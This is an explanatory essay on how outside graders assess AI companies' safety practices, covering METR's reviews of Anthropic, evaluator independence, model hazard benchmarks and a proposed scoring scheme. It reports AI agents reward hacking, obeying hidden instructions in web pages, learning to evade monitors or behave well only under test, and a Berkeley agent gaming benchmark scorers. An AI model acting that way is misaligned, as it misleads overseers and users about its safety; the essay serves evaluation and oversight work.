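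The review of Anthropic's August report was more critical on substance. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Internal access made a difference here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Since the policy's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the pace of progress, the two versions would give readers rather different impressions of how close the company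 was.

### What readers have to take on trust

On the same day in November, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could not discuss.

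Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits Anthropic commercially, as he acknowledged. With the redactions, a scorecard could use METR's conclusions but couldn't check them, although METR has less reason than Anthropic to make Anthropic look good.

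A grader comparing companies would also want the same outsiders to examine several of them in the same period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, so that it could assess the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. With a few exceptions that METR noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But all four companies took part voluntarily, so a developer with something to hide could decline.

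### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

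Anthropic has gone further with its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

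Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report at this tier. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. A scorecard that gave every "independent evaluation" the same credit would not reflect whether the evaluator can publish unfavorable findings without the company's approval.

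On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. They are only a first phase, so the company may still grant that access.

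McCandlish said METR's November study was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it, so the study is not yet a test of the new terms.

So far, companies have mostly given outsiders access voluntarily. That should change in Illinois in 2028, when SB 315's audit requirement begins. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry could help the public see who the auditors are, but by itself it wouldn't stop a company from choosing the most agreeable registered auditor.

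### Who chooses and who pays

Companies usually pay for their own financial audits. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also cite research on financial audits in which such incentives biased findings in management's favor. Many AI assessors are small, so losing one large client could ruin them. Some of their staff used to work for AI companies and may still hold shares they can't sell.

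METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among its requirements, and Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

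Critics think independence requires more. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has close ties to AI companies through its members' donors and staff. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the employment check in the forum's standard for independent evaluations misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that it can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access next time if its report is harsh.

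His concern about access is hard to answer, because even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company's cooperation to do its work. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. These are reasons to expect bias, but they aren't evidence of it. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, and later that the company might have crossed a threshold without declaring it. An evaluator that was mainly afraid of losing access probably wouldn't have published either finding, although outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been harsher if it didn't depend on that access.

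### Grading the models instead

Outsiders can avoid much of this dependence by testing models that anyone can use. The largest recent effort is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. The benchmarks measure, among other things, how often attackers can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, and how often an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document.

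One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good result without really doing the task. Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios, records the share of runs in which it cheats, and averages the 25 shares. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. At the high end, iAfrica reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

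Google DeepMind's case shows what is wrong with turning this into a ranking of companies, even though OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the two highest framework scores, take the top seven places between them.

| Google DeepMind model | Benchmark | Rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Reward hacking | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Reward hacking | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reward hacking | 62.8% |
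| Gemini 4 Argon | Hidden instructions, within 15 attacks | 2.3% |

Google DeepMind built all four models, presumably under the same safety framework. A grader would rank the company last based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating but first based on Gemini 4 Argon's resistance to hidden instructions.

Even a fair average over all of a company's models would not measure its risk management. A company can build a badly behaved model, notice this and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A tracker that covers only released models would miss that good decision. Another company might release a model with hardly any testing and be lucky that it behaves well. How much harm a model can do also depends on who has access to it, how well the company contains it during tests, and how fast the company reacts when something goes wrong.

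Model tests are most useful to a grader when a framework contains a number that outsiders can check. If a company promised that its safeguards would fail in fewer than 5% of attempts to get help with biological weapons, outsiders could test that by attacking the model. Few frameworks make this possible. xAI has a limit of this kind, but it applies to an internal set of questions.

### Ways to game the tests

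A model that can recognize a test may behave well only during the test. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training can teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. A company that rewards a model for good results and penalizes it for getting caught cheating may unintentionally teach it to avoid getting caught. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test.

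Benchmarks can also have flaws that a model or a developer can exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that Berkeley researchers built to attack the scoring software instead of doing the tasks. It scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the eighth without solving any tasks. These benchmarks measured ability, but a similar flaw in a safety test could make a model look safer than it is.

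Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but a company can still read what the benchmark covers and train for that sort of situation. If the model then cheats less only in situations like the 25 scenarios, the lower rate is misleading, though the tracker has done some good if the improvement is general. A very low average also depends heavily on which scenarios are included. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would score 0.8% (20 ÷ 25), the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding one more scenario in which it cheats could double its rate.

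Graders who test models can have ties to developers too. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it is releasing 12 benchmarks it developed with Nvidia, whose models it grades. There is no sign of favouritism so far, as Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on hidden instructions, following them 94.3% of the time.

Surveys are easier to game than tests because the company writes the answers. It can describe its best team, skip awkward questions or not reply at all, as four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index did. Selection can also happen without bad intent. In its staff survey, Anthropic asked only the five employees with the more worrying answers to clarify them. If some of the other eleven had also misread the question, and would have given a more worrying answer on reflection, the follow-up would have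 missed them. METR thought this a minor issue and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

### How far graders agree

Little evidence exists on whether independent graders would give a company the same marks for its conduct. SaferAI's graders settled their differences before publishing, and the Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. The best figure comes from the study of the White House commitments, in which two researchers working separately agreed on 76% of yes-or-no judgements.

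Chance could account for much of that agreement. Companies earned about 53% of the points, and two people who awarded points at random at that rate would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The researchers' agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They were also answering fairly simple questions from public documents, and judging whether a release was wise is harder.

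Reviewers with more access may still disagree. METR's staff spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and still disagreed about parts of the result. METR attributes some of the uncertainty to evidence with several plausible interpretations, which left Anthropic's own researchers unsure too.

Graders of model behaviour can at least repeat a test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks against human review. An AI judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. Human graders would presumably disagree on the ambiguous ones too.

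However, different benchmarks for the same behaviour give very different numbers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, most of them older than the ones in Gray Swan's tracker.

| Benchmark | Lowest rate reported | Highest rate reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench, Center for AI Safety | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
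| Thaman | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |

Two of these tests include Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's and 11% in CheatBench. Both tests place Anthropic near the top and xAI near the bottom, but they may disagree about OpenAI. OpenAI's models lead Gray Swan's list, while the runner-up in CheatBench was Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which cheated in 39% of runs. If CheatBench included an OpenAI model, that model cheated in at least 39% of runs, though it was probably an earlier version.

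A grader using such results would do better to rely on large differences that show up in several tests than on any one percentage.

### Scoring one provision three times

Scorecards could make empty clauses less rewarding by grading conduct as well as text. For example, a company might promise that an outside team will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. A grader could score three things from 0 to 100: how firm and specific the written promise is, how consistently the company has kept it, and how well the company reasoned from the results when it decided whether to release the model. The overall score would be the average of the three, but the written score could count for at most 25 points more than the score for what the company did, to limit the credit for text without evidence of use.

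Birch, an invented company, scores 75 for a good written clause that specifies when outside tests take place but doesn't let the testers publish. It released four models this year but can show an outside test before only one of them, so it scores 25 for implementation. The memo it published for that release mentions the testers' warnings but hardly explains why the safeguards were enough, so the grader gives the decision 25. Because of the cap, the written score counts as 50 (25 + 25) instead of 75. Birch's overall score is 33, the average of 50, 25 and 25.

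Here is how it compares with three other invented companies.

| Company | Written | Done | Decision | Average without the cap | Average with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 8 |
| Birch | 75 | 25 | 25 | 42 | 33 |
| Cedar | 50 | 75 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| Dogwood | 20 | 30 | 20 | 23 | 23 |

A grader who read only the frameworks would rank Alder first and Cedar third. Counting all three scores puts Cedar first and Alder third. The cap then puts Alder last, behind Dogwood, which wrote very little but did some testing. With the cap, a company can gain at most about 8 points on the provision from text alone, compared with 33 without it.

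The rule penalizes companies that disclose little. Suppose Alder tested every model and made careful decisions, and a grader who saw its records would give it 90 for implementation and 80 for decisions. Its score should be 87, but it gets 8 because it has published nothing. The cap accounts for about 22 of the roughly 78 lost points, and the zeros for missing evidence account for the rest. Some companies will deserve the low score because they could easily have published a test report, but others may have good reasons for not disclosing more, especially about security.

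A scorecard could grade Alder more accurately by printing a range, from 8 if the company did nothing to 97 if its conduct was perfect. Readers would then see that the grader doesn't know where in that range the score belongs, which they can't tell from an 8 alone.

An auditor with internal access could narrow the range without publishing secrets. If an auditor confirmed that Alder had tested every model, Alder would score 90 for implementation, and the cap would no longer reduce its written score. Even if it scored zero for its decisions, it would have 60 points, just behind Cedar. Companies with good practices and private records would then have a reason to give auditors access.

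The cap needs an exception for clauses a company has had no occasion to use. A company that promises to pause development if its safeguards fall short may never have had to pause, and it shouldn't lose credit for that. The grader could lift the cap until the occasion arises, or accept a rehearsal as evidence.

Companies would try to game this design too. Birch, for example, might have documented only the release it handled best. For the second score, the grader can limit this by first listing all the releases, then marking the company down for each one that lacks evidence. For the decision score, someone other than Birch would have to pick the release, and Birch would have to hand over its records.
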